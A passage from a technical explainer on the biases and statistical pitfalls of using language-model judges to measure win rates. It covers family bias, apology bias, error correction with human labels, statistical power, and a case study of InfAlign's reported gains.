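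A judge can also seem to favour its own answers out of ignorance, because a model that gets a question wrong will probably accept the same wrong answer when it acts as the judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as bias.

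Awuni and colleagues applied the same principle to families of models. A judge from each of four families compared responses from all four, in both orders, and no model judged its own output. For each family's responses, the researchers compared the share of wins given by that family's judge with the average share given by the other three.

| Family that wrote the response | Wins with its own family's judge | Wins with the other judges | Difference |
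|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

(Llama's difference reflects rounding.) The average is 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. A simpler calculation, which compares how each judge treats its own family and the others, would misleadingly make Qwen's judge look very biased and Yi's not biased at all, because Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

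Familiarity probably explains part of the effect. On average, the judges assigned each word of text from their own family about twice the probability they assigned to each word of text from other families. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Adjusting for human quality ratings, on the pairs that had them, didn't reduce it at all.

Studies differ on which model families show this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that, after controlling for quality, Claude and GPT judges scored responses from their own families higher, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The two studies used different methods and may have used different Llama models.

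This bias matters less when a method is tested against the model it started from, because both responses come from the same family and much of the advantage should cancel out. It has more effect when the baseline is another company's model or human-written responses. A policy trained on text or labels from the judge's model family may also have learned a style similar to the judge's own.

*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias in several popular reward models, which scored certain models' responses much higher than votes on Chatbot Arena would justify. One of the overvalued models was a small Gemma model trained on preferences. The method subtracts a constant from an overvalued model's scores so that its win rate against a reference model matches the one implied by human votes. It then uses the adjusted scores to relabel pairs of responses and train the reward model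 further. Accuracy on a reward-model benchmark rose by only 0.74 points on average, and the method treats the votes as correct, although voters have biases too.

The usual remedy for family bias is to use a judge from a model family that produced neither response, or a panel with equal numbers from each family. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's make-up changed 18.5% of outcomes relative to a balanced panel. Human raters belong to no model family, so a sample of their ratings is a useful check.

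### Apologies and safety

Many safe responses begin with an apology, so a safety judge can learn to treat the apology itself as a sign of safety.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this on 2,303 pairs of responses about subjects such as misinformation, self-harm and toxicity. In one example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and the response provides them. The researchers made a copy that apologises and says a chatbot can't respond to the request, then provides the same tweets. The two responses are equally harmful, so the correct verdict is a tie.

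The researchers also ran a more realistic test, in which the judges compared responses from two different models. They added the apology to every response from one model and measured the change in its win rate. In the table, the lead is the apologetic copy's share of wins minus its share of losses.

| Judge | Lead of the apologetic copy | Change in a model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 points | +15 points |
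| GPT-4o | 83 points | +13 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 points | +10 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 points | +6 points |
| Mistral Large | 39 points | +1 point |
| Command R Plus | −2 points | +1 point |
| Command R | −49 points | −8 points |

The effect is smaller in the second test because the responses also differ in other ways that the judge can use. Even so, 15 points is enough to make a method look much safer when only an opening sentence has changed. Harmlessness training often teaches a model to apologise, so with most of these judges the bias favours the aligned policy over its baseline.

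These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. The test needs no human labels, so evaluators can easily repeat it with their own judge.

Response order had an even larger effect in some cases. Claude 3 Haiku's preference for the second response changed win rates by 29 points, and GPT-4o's by 15. Yet GPT-4o showed no order bias when the two responses were identical, probably because it detected that they matched. Testing with identical responses can therefore miss order bias.

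The other features mattered less. Longer wording changed win rates by less than 2.5 points, and a closing offer of further help changed them by at most 2. A fake citation never noticeably raised a model's win rate, and it lowered the rate by up to 8 points.

The judges agreed with the majority of three trained annotators 62% to 71% of the time, but those with higher agreement weren't consistently more resistant to bias. If most safe responses in a dataset contain an apology, a judge can agree with people by checking for the word "sorry". Larger models agreed with people more often than smaller ones from the same family, but they weren't consistently less biased.

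Reward models can also score responses higher for sounding like refusals. Revel and colleagues used regression to separate the influence of different features on a reward model's scores, and found that the model put more weight on refusal after training on Anthropic's data, even with harmlessness held constant. An evaluator can check any reward model for this bias by scoring harmful responses with and without an apology.

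Deleting apologies before judging is an incomplete remedy, because in a short refusal the apology may be the whole response. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had some success with a panel of Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and Command R Plus. They chose the judges partly for their opposing biases, since Llama 3 70B tended to favour the first response and Claude 3 Sonnet the second. The panel was more resistant to bias than most single judges, but apologies and response order still affected its verdicts.

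The researchers also suggest asking a narrower question, such as whether the response contains misinformation. This should help with the chemtrail tweets, because an apology doesn't make their claims true. But the evaluator has to know in advance which kinds of harm to ask about, and they did not test the idea.

### When length or tone is part of quality

These corrections may remove things that people want. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a correction for length, acknowledges that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. A friendly tone can make an answer easier to accept, and a list can make it easier to use. A judge that ignores length, tone and formatting will therefore be less accurate at predicting which response users will choose.

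When an automated judge measures general quality, its preference for lists should be compared with people's own. The judge needs correction if it favors lists far more than people do, but not if its preference is about as strong as theirs. A judge's preference doesn't prove that users benefit, since outputs with no meaningful content have achieved high automated win rates.

A harmlessness score should not reward length or warmth for their own sake. A three-paragraph refusal to explain how to build a bomb is no safer than a one-sentence refusal. If the longer one is kinder or more useful, a separate helpfulness score can record that.

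Sometimes a response's extra words or tone do affect safety. An answer about a medicine may be longer because it includes a warning about overdoses, and a contemptuous reply to someone in distress can do harm through its tone alone. A judge that prefers the warning or the kinder reply isn't biased, because that response is safer. A useful check is whether removing the feature would make anyone less safe. Removing the overdose warning would, but removing its bold type probably wouldn't.

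Agreement with human raters doesn't show that an automated judge measures safety if the raters were asked which response they preferred overall. Both may favor longer, warmer responses, so their agreement may reflect those qualities rather than safety.

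## How judge errors change a measured win rate

A judge's mistakes can make a real improvement look smaller than it is, or make an improvement appear where there is none. Which happens depends mainly on whether the mistakes favour one of the two models.

### Errors that affect both models equally

Suppose a judge picks the better response with probability a, whichever model wrote it, and let w be the true win rate. The aligned policy is credited with a win if its response is better and the judge is right, or if its response is worse and the judge is wrong:

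measured win rate = aw + (1 − a)(1 − w) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)w

With a judge that is 77% accurate, a true win rate of 60% appears as 23% + 0.54 × 60% = 55.4%. A true win rate of 70% appears as 60.8%, so a 10-point gap between two methods shrinks to 5.4 points. A method that was better on every prompt would score 77%.

The same formula can be written as

measured win rate − 50% = (2a − 1) × (w − 50%)

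Every lead over 50% shrinks by the same factor. The factor is positive for any judge that does better than chance, so these errors don't reverse a lead. This also holds with ties if they count as half and the judge favours neither side when two responses are equally good. The main effect is that more comparisons are needed to detect a lead. The number grows roughly with the inverse square of the measured lead, so a judge with 77% accuracy needs about 3.4 times as many comparisons as a perfect one.

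The measured ranking of two methods is reliable only if the judge is equally accurate on the prompts where each does well. Suppose half the prompts are about weapons, where the judge is right 90% of the time, and half are about medicine, where it is right 60% of the time. The ranking could then be wrong if one method does better on weapons and the other does better on medicine.

| | Weapons | Medicine | Overall |
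|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, true win rate | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Method A, measured | 50% | 58% | 54% |
| Method B, true win rate | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Method B, measured | 74% | 50% | 62% |

The judge isn't biased toward either method, but B has the higher measured win rate because A's improvement is on prompts that the judge often gets wrong.

### Errors that favour one model

Now suppose that a new method and an established one are equally good, so the true win rate is 50%. In 10% of pairs the judge picks the longer response regardless of merit, and in the rest it is always right. The new method writes the longer response in 80% of pairs. Its measured win rate is

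0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80% = 53%

The whole three-point gain comes from length. A method with the same difference in length and a true win rate of 48% would have a measured win rate of 51.2% and appear to be ahead.

When this judge goes by length, it still picks the better response half the time, so it is right on 95% of all pairs. The table gives three situations that each produce a measured win rate of 53%.

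| Judge's errors | Accuracy | True win rate | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for both models | 77% | 55.6% | 53% |
| Equal for both models | 95% | 53.3% | 53% |
| Favour the longer response | 95% | 50.0% | 53% |

Accuracy alone therefore can't tell an evaluator whether a small gain is understated or invented.

Two numbers describe the judge better. Let q₁ be the share of pairs on which the judge agrees with people when people prefer the new method's response, and q₀ the share on which it agrees when they prefer the other response. Then

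measured win rate = q₁w + (1 − q₀)(1 − w)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that an imperfect judge gives the right win rate only when the true win rate is (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁). It overstates lower win rates and understates higher ones. If q₀ and q₁ are equal, this value is 50%. In the length example, q₁ is 98% and q₀ is 92%, which makes it 80%, so the judge overstates the new method's win rate unless the method is better on at least 80% of prompts.

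Real judges' error rates can be much more lopsided. In *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, compare stories and summaries. With one prompt, it agreed with people on 78.2% of pairs when they preferred the first model's text and on 52.6% when they preferred the second's. At those rates, two equally good models would appear to have win rates of 62.8% and 37.2%. The researchers had corrected for response order, so position bias doesn't explain the difference. They suggest that when one model is much stronger, its wins are easier to recognise than its losses. If so, lopsided error rates don't necessarily mean the judge is biased, but a formula that assumes a single accuracy will still give the wrong win rate.

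A judge can agree with human votes more often than another judge does and still rank models less accurately. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* compares judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena on responses from 20 models. On hard prompts, always picking the longer response matched 59.8% of votes, while the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched 56.6%. Yet the reward model's ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, compared with 0.34 for the length rule. Presumably the reward model's mistakes mostly cancelled out, whereas the length rule always favoured models that wrote longer responses.

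Accuracy seems to matter more than rank correlation when choosing a reward model for training. LMArena trained a small model with each of nine reward models and collected about 12,000 votes on the results. A reward model's accuracy was the best predictor of those votes, while its rank correlation barely predicted them.

More verdicts from the same judge can't separate quality from bias. Suppose a judge consistently favours a long response over a short one, with log-odds of 1. Quality may account for all of that preference, or it may account for 0.4 and length for the other 0.6. Both explanations predict the same verdicts. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for any fixed feature of a response when each response has its own unknown quality. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave them no further information about the split.

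A statistical correction for length depends on an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to length. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, such a correction helped on a benchmark built to trick judges with attractive but worse answers, and made results worse on two others. It stopped helping once the correlation between quality and length reached a value between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup. They propose either showing the judge the same content at two lengths or checking the correction against a few trusted human labels.

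### Why accuracy on a test set may not carry over

To use any of these formulas, an evaluator needs the judge's accuracy on the comparison at hand. Papers usually report its accuracy on a preference test set instead, and the two accuracies can differ for four reasons.

Errors in the human labels can distort a judge's measured accuracy. The reward model that Mudgal and colleagues trained matched 70.9% of test labels. If 85% of those labels were right, and the reward model's mistakes were unrelated to the labels' mistakes, its real accuracy would be (70.9% − 15%) / 70% = 79.9%. For a measured win rate of 55%, an evaluator who used 70.9% as the accuracy would calculate a corrected win rate of 62%, when the right answer would be 58%. But a judge trained on similar labels may have learned the same mistakes, in which case its real accuracy could be lower than its test score.

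Test pairs may also be easier to judge than the pairs in a win-rate evaluation. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2025), a benchmark for reward models, used GPT-4 to label pairs and checked a sample against human annotators. GPT-4 agreed with people on 89.1% of harmlessness pairs from the older RewardBench, where one response is a refusal and the other is harmful. Agreement was 78.0% on RMB's own pairs, some of which contain two harmless responses of different quality. If errors affected both models equally, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7.8 points at 89.1% accuracy and 5.6 points at 78.0%. Comparing a model before and after harmlessness training may well produce pairs like RMB's, especially if the model was already fairly safe.

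Judge accuracy also varies by task. ArmoRM matched 78.7% of RMB's helpfulness labels but 66.3% of its harmlessness labels. Those labels come from GPT-4, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-4 and may be inflated for related judges, such as GPT-4o, which had the highest harmlessness score at 81.4%.

Finally, the responses in the test set come from other models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark single answers to exam questions as correct or incorrect. He summarises a judge by Youden's J, which is q₁ + q₀ − 1, where q₁ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, and the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by J. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J over plain accuracy for choosing judges.

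On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. The judge and the questions were the same, so no single accuracy figure would have described the judge. In a harmlessness test, the judge's accuracy could also differ between the two policies if the aligned policy apologises before harmful answers and the baseline doesn't.

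### Correcting a win rate with human labels

If people label a small sample of the pairs, an evaluator can estimate the judge's errors on the actual comparison. Suppose a judge compares an aligned policy with its baseline on 2,000 prompts and prefers the aligned policy 58% of the time. On another 200 prompts, drawn in the same way, both people and the judge choose:

| | Judge picks aligned | Judge picks baseline |
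|---|---|---|
| People pick aligned | 85 | 15 |
| People pick baseline | 30 | 70 |

One correction estimates the two error rates separately and then solves the earlier formula for w. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem:

w = (measured win rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is 85% and q₀ is 70%, so the corrected win rate is (0.58 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.55 = 50.9%, which reduces the lead over 50% from 8 points to 0.9.

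*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

w = people's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the 2,000 − judge's rate in the sample)

In the sample, people preferred the aligned policy 50% of the time and the judge 57.5%. The judge's rate on the larger set is 0.5 points higher, which suggests the sample was slightly unfavourable to the aligned policy. Basic PPI sets λ to 1 and adds the full 0.5 points to the human rate. A refinement called PPI++ sets λ to the value that makes the estimate most precise, which is about 0.51 here.

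| Estimate | Win rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 58.0% | ±2.2 points, ignoring judge errors |
| Two error rates | 50.9% | ±11.0 points |
| PPI | 50.5% | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 50.3% | ±5.9 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 50.0% | ±6.9 points |

The judge alone gives the narrowest margin and probably the worst estimate. The two-error-rate correction is less precise than the human labels alone, because it enlarges all the sampling error by dividing it by a J of 0.55. PPI++ is the most precise of the corrected estimates, but only slightly more precise than the human labels alone. With it, 200 human labels are about as informative as 280 would be without the judge.

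All these corrections count the human labels as the truth, so they can't remove a preference that the raters share with the judge.

The corrections also differ in what they require of the labelled sample. PPI needs labelled pairs that are representative of the comparison. The two-error-rate method can use pairs with a different win rate, as long as q₀ and q₁ are the same in both sets. In a simulation, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* held the true win rate at 50% and varied the rate in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Only the two-error-rate estimate remained unbiased throughout. Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every new method is safe only if those rates are the same on each method's responses.

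When a judge's error rates differ between kinds of response, such as short and long ones, an evaluator can estimate the rates separately for each kind and then combine the corrected results. This requires enough human labels for each kind. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows for this variation in error rates.

### How well the corrections work

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested the two-error-rate correction on Chatbot Arena votes, using 10% of the labelled pairs to estimate the judge's errors. The correction brought the average bias in six models' win rates close to zero. However, the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to detect a gain of a few points.

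Lower bias didn't always produce a better ranking. The researchers repeated the test with 100 random splits of the data and counted how often each method put all six models in the right order.

| Judge | Share of pairs used for correction | Right order, uncorrected | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
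| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1 already ranked the models well, so with few labels the correction mostly added noise.

When the judge's two error rates are equal and judge verdicts are unlimited, the two-error-rate correction can estimate the win rate more precisely than the human labels alone only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. None of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the general version of this condition on Chatbot Arena comparisons. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, where agreeing with people was easier.

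PPI++ makes better use of a weak judge. When the true win rate is near 50% and the judge's error rates are equal, a judge with 77% accuracy makes each human label worth about 1.4 labels used without the judge, and one with 85% accuracy makes it worth 2. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) gives a limit on this gain in its subtitle: "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data".

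Human labels from a different comparison are unreliable for correcting a win rate. Gao and colleagues used a version of the two-error-rate formula that allows for uncertainty in the rates, with human labels from other pairs of models. The average error in the win rate fell from 16.7 points to 11.2 on summaries, but rose from 7.9 to 12.9 on one set of stories. They advise against borrowing labels unless the judge's win rates are similar in both comparisons. When the labels came from the comparison itself, labelling 30% of the pairs was generally enough to improve on the raw win rate. That is a lot of labelling, and the human labels alone may then give a usable answer.

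Fiedler shows how badly it can fail to assume that a judge has the same error rates for both models. The table gives the accuracy difference between Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge alone | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Two error rates, shared by both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
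| Two error rates, estimated for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the uncorrected judge put it well behind, and the shared correction put it further behind. Both 95% intervals excluded the true difference. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53, which reflected the uncertainty but was too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but misestimated the size of its lead. Gemma's very low J was an early sign of these problems.

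There was less warning of a problem in maths, where the judge's J was moderate for both models and the difference between the two values could have been chance. Applying the same correction to both models still turned a near-tie into an apparently clear win for Qwen. These tests score single answers, so they are most like a comparison of two harmless rates. An evaluator who corrects the harmless rates of an aligned policy and its baseline should therefore label responses from both.

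Fiedler recommends reporting q₀, q₁ and J for each model, with confidence intervals. If these values look bad, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of searching for the estimator with the best result. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the judge to supplement human raters. The judge rates every response, people rate a subsample, and the evaluator calculates in advance how many ratings of each kind the study needs. More of the human ratings go to the kinds of response where the judge predicts them poorly. In a harmlessness test, that would probably mean fewer human ratings for flat refusals and more for borderline medical advice.

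## How to read a gain of a few percentage points

A win rate that rises from 50% to 53% has gained 3 percentage points, which is a relative gain of 6% because 3 is 6% of 50. Papers often report "a 5% gain" without specifying whether it is relative or in percentage points. Starting from 50%, it could be 2.5 points or 5.

Readers also need to know what a gain is measured against. Suppose a new method wins 60% of its comparisons with the baseline and an established method wins 57%. The new method is 10 points above the neutral 50%, which suggests that its training worked. But it is only 3 points above the established method, and this gap matters more to someone choosing between the two.

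### Points, log-odds and Elo

A gain of three percentage points in win rate is a larger improvement near the top of the scale than in the middle. Log-odds, ln(w / (1 − w)) for a win rate w, reflect this because they measure wins relative to losses. One unit of log-odds equals about 174 Elo points.

| Change in win rate | Gain in log-odds | Gain in Elo | Fall in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 53% | 0.12 | 21 | 6% |
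| 75% to 78% | 0.17 | 29 | 12% |
| 92% to 95% | 0.50 | 87 | 38% |

If the reward used for selection is also the judge and there are no ties, best-of-N beats a single sample from the same model N times for every loss, so its log-odds of winning are ln N. Best-of-9 wins 90% of the time and best-of-19 wins 95%, so gaining those 5 points takes more than twice as many samples. In a direct comparison, best-of-19 would beat best-of-9 in 19 of 28 cases, or 68%, which is exactly what the difference in log-odds predicts.

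For other policies the conversion is only approximate, because it treats all prompts alike. A policy that wins 50% of the time on half the prompts and 98% on the other half has an overall win rate of 74%, or 182 Elo points above the baseline. Converting each half and then averaging gives 338. Zhang and Ranganath note that a score that transforms the win rate after averaging no longer weights each prompt by its frequency. Methods tested against the same baseline keep their order, but an Elo gain on one set of prompts may not match the gain on another.

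### How much could be chance

Suppose each method in the first example answered 500 prompts, and the two sets of results are independent. The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured win rate and the rate that unlimited prompts would give:

standard error = √(w(1 − w) / n)

With n = 500, the standard error of each method's win rate is about 2.2 points. The standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.1 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 3 ± 6.1 points (1.96 standard errors either way), so the new method could be anywhere from 3 points worse to 9 points better than the established one.

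An evaluator can calculate in advance how many prompts a test needs. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a real gap of a given size. For 80% power, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm,

prompts per method = 7.85 × (w₁(1 − w₁) + w₂(1 − w₂)) / gap²

The gap is a fraction here, so 3 points is 0.03. The table gives the results for win rates near 50%.

| True gap | Prompts per method for 80% power | Power with 500 prompts |
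|---|---|---|
| 3 points | about 4,400 | 16% |
| 5 points | about 1,600 | 35% |
| 8 points | about 600 | 72% |

*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparing model evaluations and includes this calculation. It cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that standard-sized test sets in language research are too small for many effects papers report as significant.

Low power also exaggerates the gains that get reported. With 500 prompts per method, a measured gap has to exceed about 6.2 points to be statistically significant. If the true gap is 3 points, every significant result in the right direction is at least twice the true gap. A large gain in a small test is therefore less reassuring than it looks, especially if other small tests of the same method went unpublished.

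### Using the same prompts for both methods

The ±6.1 points is calculated as if the two methods' results were independent. Usually both methods answer the same prompts, and they tend to win and lose on the same ones. A *paired analysis* averages the difference between the two results on each prompt. That difference is zero when both methods win or both lose, so the uncertainty comes mainly from the prompts on which only one wins.

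The table keeps the win rates at 60% and 57% and changes only the overlap.

| Overlap between the methods | Only the new method wins | Only the established method wins | 95% margin with 500 prompts | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 25.8% | 22.8% | ±6.1 points | about 4,200 |
| Moderate | 15% | 12% | ±4.5 points | about 2,300 |
| Strong | 8% | 5% | ±3.1 points | about 1,100 |

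Two methods' wins overlap more if the evaluator compares both with the same baseline response, because both are likely to win when that response is poor. Suppose both methods behave exactly like the baseline and there are no ties. Each is then the only winner on one prompt in six if they share a baseline response, compared with one in four if they don't. Sharing the response therefore cuts the number of prompts needed by a third, even if all the prompts are equally hard.

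*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Wang as showing in 2025 that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than comparing averages.

Readers can't do this analysis from two win rates alone. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller recommends that reports on several models include pairwise differences, their standard errors and the correlation between scores. Separate intervals for each model can mislead. In the example, the intervals 60% ± 4.3 points and 57% ± 4.3 points overlap heavily, but if the models' wins also overlap strongly, the margin of error on the 3-point gap is only 3.1 points.

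### When a direct comparison is better

An evaluator can also skip the baseline and have the judge compare the two methods' responses with each other. This needs one verdict per prompt instead of two, and it helps most when both methods already beat the baseline easily.

The next table assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds for the overall win rates. The third column also assumes independent results, so pairing would lower its values.

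| Win rates against the baseline | Expected direct win rate | Prompts per method, through the baseline | Prompts, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 57% | 53% | about 4,200 | about 2,100 |
| 95% and 92% | 62% | about 1,100 | about 130 |

In the first row, a direct comparison needs slightly fewer prompts than a paired analysis with moderate overlap, and about half as many verdicts. In the second row, the direct comparison has a much larger advantage because comparing two strong methods with a weak baseline does little to distinguish them.

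*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses direct comparisons to test a replacement for the KL penalty. KL treats a shift from "cat" to "kitten" like any other change of word, while the new penalty is smaller for shifts between words with similar meanings. The paper compares policies trained with this and other penalties against a policy trained with the KL penalty, on dialogue and at several sampling temperatures, which is the comparison a developer who already uses KL would want. A lead at every temperature would show that the result doesn't depend on one favorable temperature, but not that a second training run would give the same result, because changing the temperature requires no retraining.

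A direct win rate also can't show whether either method improved on the original model, since both could be worse than it. Win rates against the original model are still needed.

### Drawing several responses per prompt

Drawing more responses to each prompt reduces the random variation from the models' responses, but not the variation from the choice of prompts. Suppose a method's win rate averages 60% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The evaluator draws ten pairs of responses for each of 500 prompts, which gives 5,000 verdicts.

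| Calculation | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| One pair per prompt | ±4.3 points |
| Ten pairs per prompt, counted as 5,000 independent results | ±1.4 points |
| Ten pairs per prompt, grouped by prompt | ±2.8 points |
| Unlimited pairs per prompt | ±2.6 points |

The second row is wrong, because ten verdicts on one prompt tend to agree. The correct calculation uses *clustered* standard errors, which treat each prompt as one unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does the equivalent by resampling whole questions, because its paraphrases of a question aren't independent.

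Mistakes of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. A reported margin of ±4 points should then be between ±6.7 and ±10, which is wide enough to leave many reported gains uncertain.

This evaluator would gain almost nothing from sampling more than about ten responses per prompt. Adding new prompts would help more. Lowering the temperature would also make results less variable, but it changes the policy under test, and Miller advises against doing it for that purpose.

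### Variation between training runs

All these margins apply to one trained model. Training again with a different random seed gives a different model, possibly with a different win rate, and a claim about a *method* has to account for that variation.

Suppose win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. If each method has one run, the difference between them has a 95% margin of ±5.5 points from run-to-run variation alone, even with unlimited prompts. Five runs of each method reduce the margin to ±2.5 points. Detecting a true 3-point gap with 80% power takes at least seven runs of each method. Running more prompts through the same two models is much cheaper and narrows the reported interval, but it can't replace those runs.

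Zhang and Ranganath studied methods that optimise a win rate directly, including standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. They found that how well the optimisation succeeded predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. A gap of a few points between two objectives may therefore mean only that one run went better. They recommend training with several seeds for these methods. For DPO and similar methods, they recommend choosing among saved versions of the model by win rate, because the training objective can improve when the win rate doesn't.

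When an evaluator picks the seed or saved version with the highest win rate, that win rate is probably a little too high because of luck on those prompts. Measuring the winner again on fresh prompts gives a fairer figure to report.

### The best point on a curve

The same luck affects a sweep, in which researchers train a model at several regularisation strengths and report the largest gap between two curves. Suppose two methods are equally good, each of nine settings is tested on 500 prompts, and the errors are independent. The gap at any one setting averages zero, with a standard error of 3.1 points. The largest of the nine gaps averages about 4.6 points in favour of the new method, so a paper could report a gain of "up to 4.6 points" even though the methods are equally good.

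Comparing the new method with the *best* of several rivals offsets some of this, because luck has probably raised the best rival's score too. If there are four rivals, all as good as the new method, the largest of the nine gaps still averages roughly 1.7 points. These figures change if the settings share prompts, because the errors are then correlated.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the setting on one set of prompts and measuring the gap on another. They can also report the gap at a KL value fixed in advance, or the average gap along the curve. If they test every gap, they need to correct for the number of tests.

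*evalci* corrects for multiple tests across every pair of models in the comparison, including any its user might prefer to leave out. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the methods were equal. *evalci* offers Holm's method, among other options, which sorts the p-values and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value would fall below the one before it, it is raised to match. For example, p-values of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04 from three tests are all significant at the 5% level before correction. Holm's method adjusts them to 0.036, 0.06 and 0.06, so only the first remains significant.

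### InfAlign as a test case

*InfAlign* (Balashankar et al., ICML 2025) reports gains of this size. Its three tasks are helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic's dialogues and summarization of Reddit posts. The starting model was PaLM-2 S, fine-tuned on the preferred responses in each dataset.

Their method trains a policy for the way people will use it. If users will see the best of four responses, training should reward occasional excellence. If an attacker will look for the worst of four, it should remove the weakest responses. Each response first gets its calibrated reward u, its rank among 100 baseline responses. Training then replaces u with one of two functions:

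best-of-4: e^(10u)

worst-of-4: −e^(−10u)

The first function increases the reward more when a response moves from rank 0.9 to rank 1 than when it moves from 0 to 0.9. With the second function, moving from 0 to 0.1 gives 63% of the total possible increase. PPO then maximises the transformed reward with the usual KL penalty.

The researchers compared this method with PPO on the original reward, IPO, and two methods that imitate best-of-N (BoNBoN and BOND). The judge was a separate reward model built on the larger PaLM-2 M. The last column gives the largest gain over the best competing method.

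| Task | Measure | Judge accuracy | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Best-of-4 win rate | 77.7% | 3% |
| Harmlessness | Worst-of-4 win rate | 77.0% | 5% |
| Summaries | Best-of-4 win rate | 76.4% | 8% |

The accuracies are respectable, since Balashankar and colleagues note that people often agree with each other less than 77% of the time on these tasks. If the judge's errors favoured neither method, they would shrink a true gap of about 9 points to 5. That calculation is for single responses, but in a worst-of-4 comparison, the lowest-scoring response may be one that the judge scored too low.

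The paper reports its gains with only a percent sign, but they are probably percentage points, because they describe gaps between plotted win rates. If the 5% gain were instead relative to a rival's win rate of 80%, it would be 4 points.

The text doesn't give the number of test prompts or mention confidence intervals or repeated training runs. Baselight's *Helpful-Harmless Assistant Dataset (For RLHF)*, a third-party copy of Anthropic's data, lists 2,304 harmlessness test examples, but it is unknown whether the researchers used all of them. The table roughly calculates how much the number of prompts matters, assuming win rates near 80% and independent results. Its last column accounts for a choice among 36 gaps, from four rivals at nine settings.

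| Test prompts | Margin for one gap chosen in advance | Margin for the largest of 36 gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±5.0 points | ±8.1 points |
| 2,304 | ±2.3 points | ±3.8 points |

With the full test set, a 5-point gain on harmlessness would be too large to attribute to the choice of prompts, even after allowing for selection, but with 500 prompts it wouldn't be. A 3-point gain on helpfulness would be doubtful in either case, unless pairing reduced the margin substantially. Neither row includes variation between training runs.

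### What the gains establish

The paper offers better evidence for the direction of the gains than for their size. Balashankar and colleagues calculated which functions should suit each measure in a simplified setting, without training any language model. The results from trained models matched these calculations. A factor of 10 in the exponent did best for best-of-4, and a factor of −10 did best for worst-of-4. For best-of-2 on helpfulness, a factor of 5 did best in both the calculation and the trained models. A predicted pattern like this is unlikely to arise by chance.

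On helpfulness, the method also beat the competing methods when N was 2, 4 or 32. These results support one another less than they seem to because they share a dataset and a judge. Several may also come from the same trained models, so one lucky training run could raise them all.

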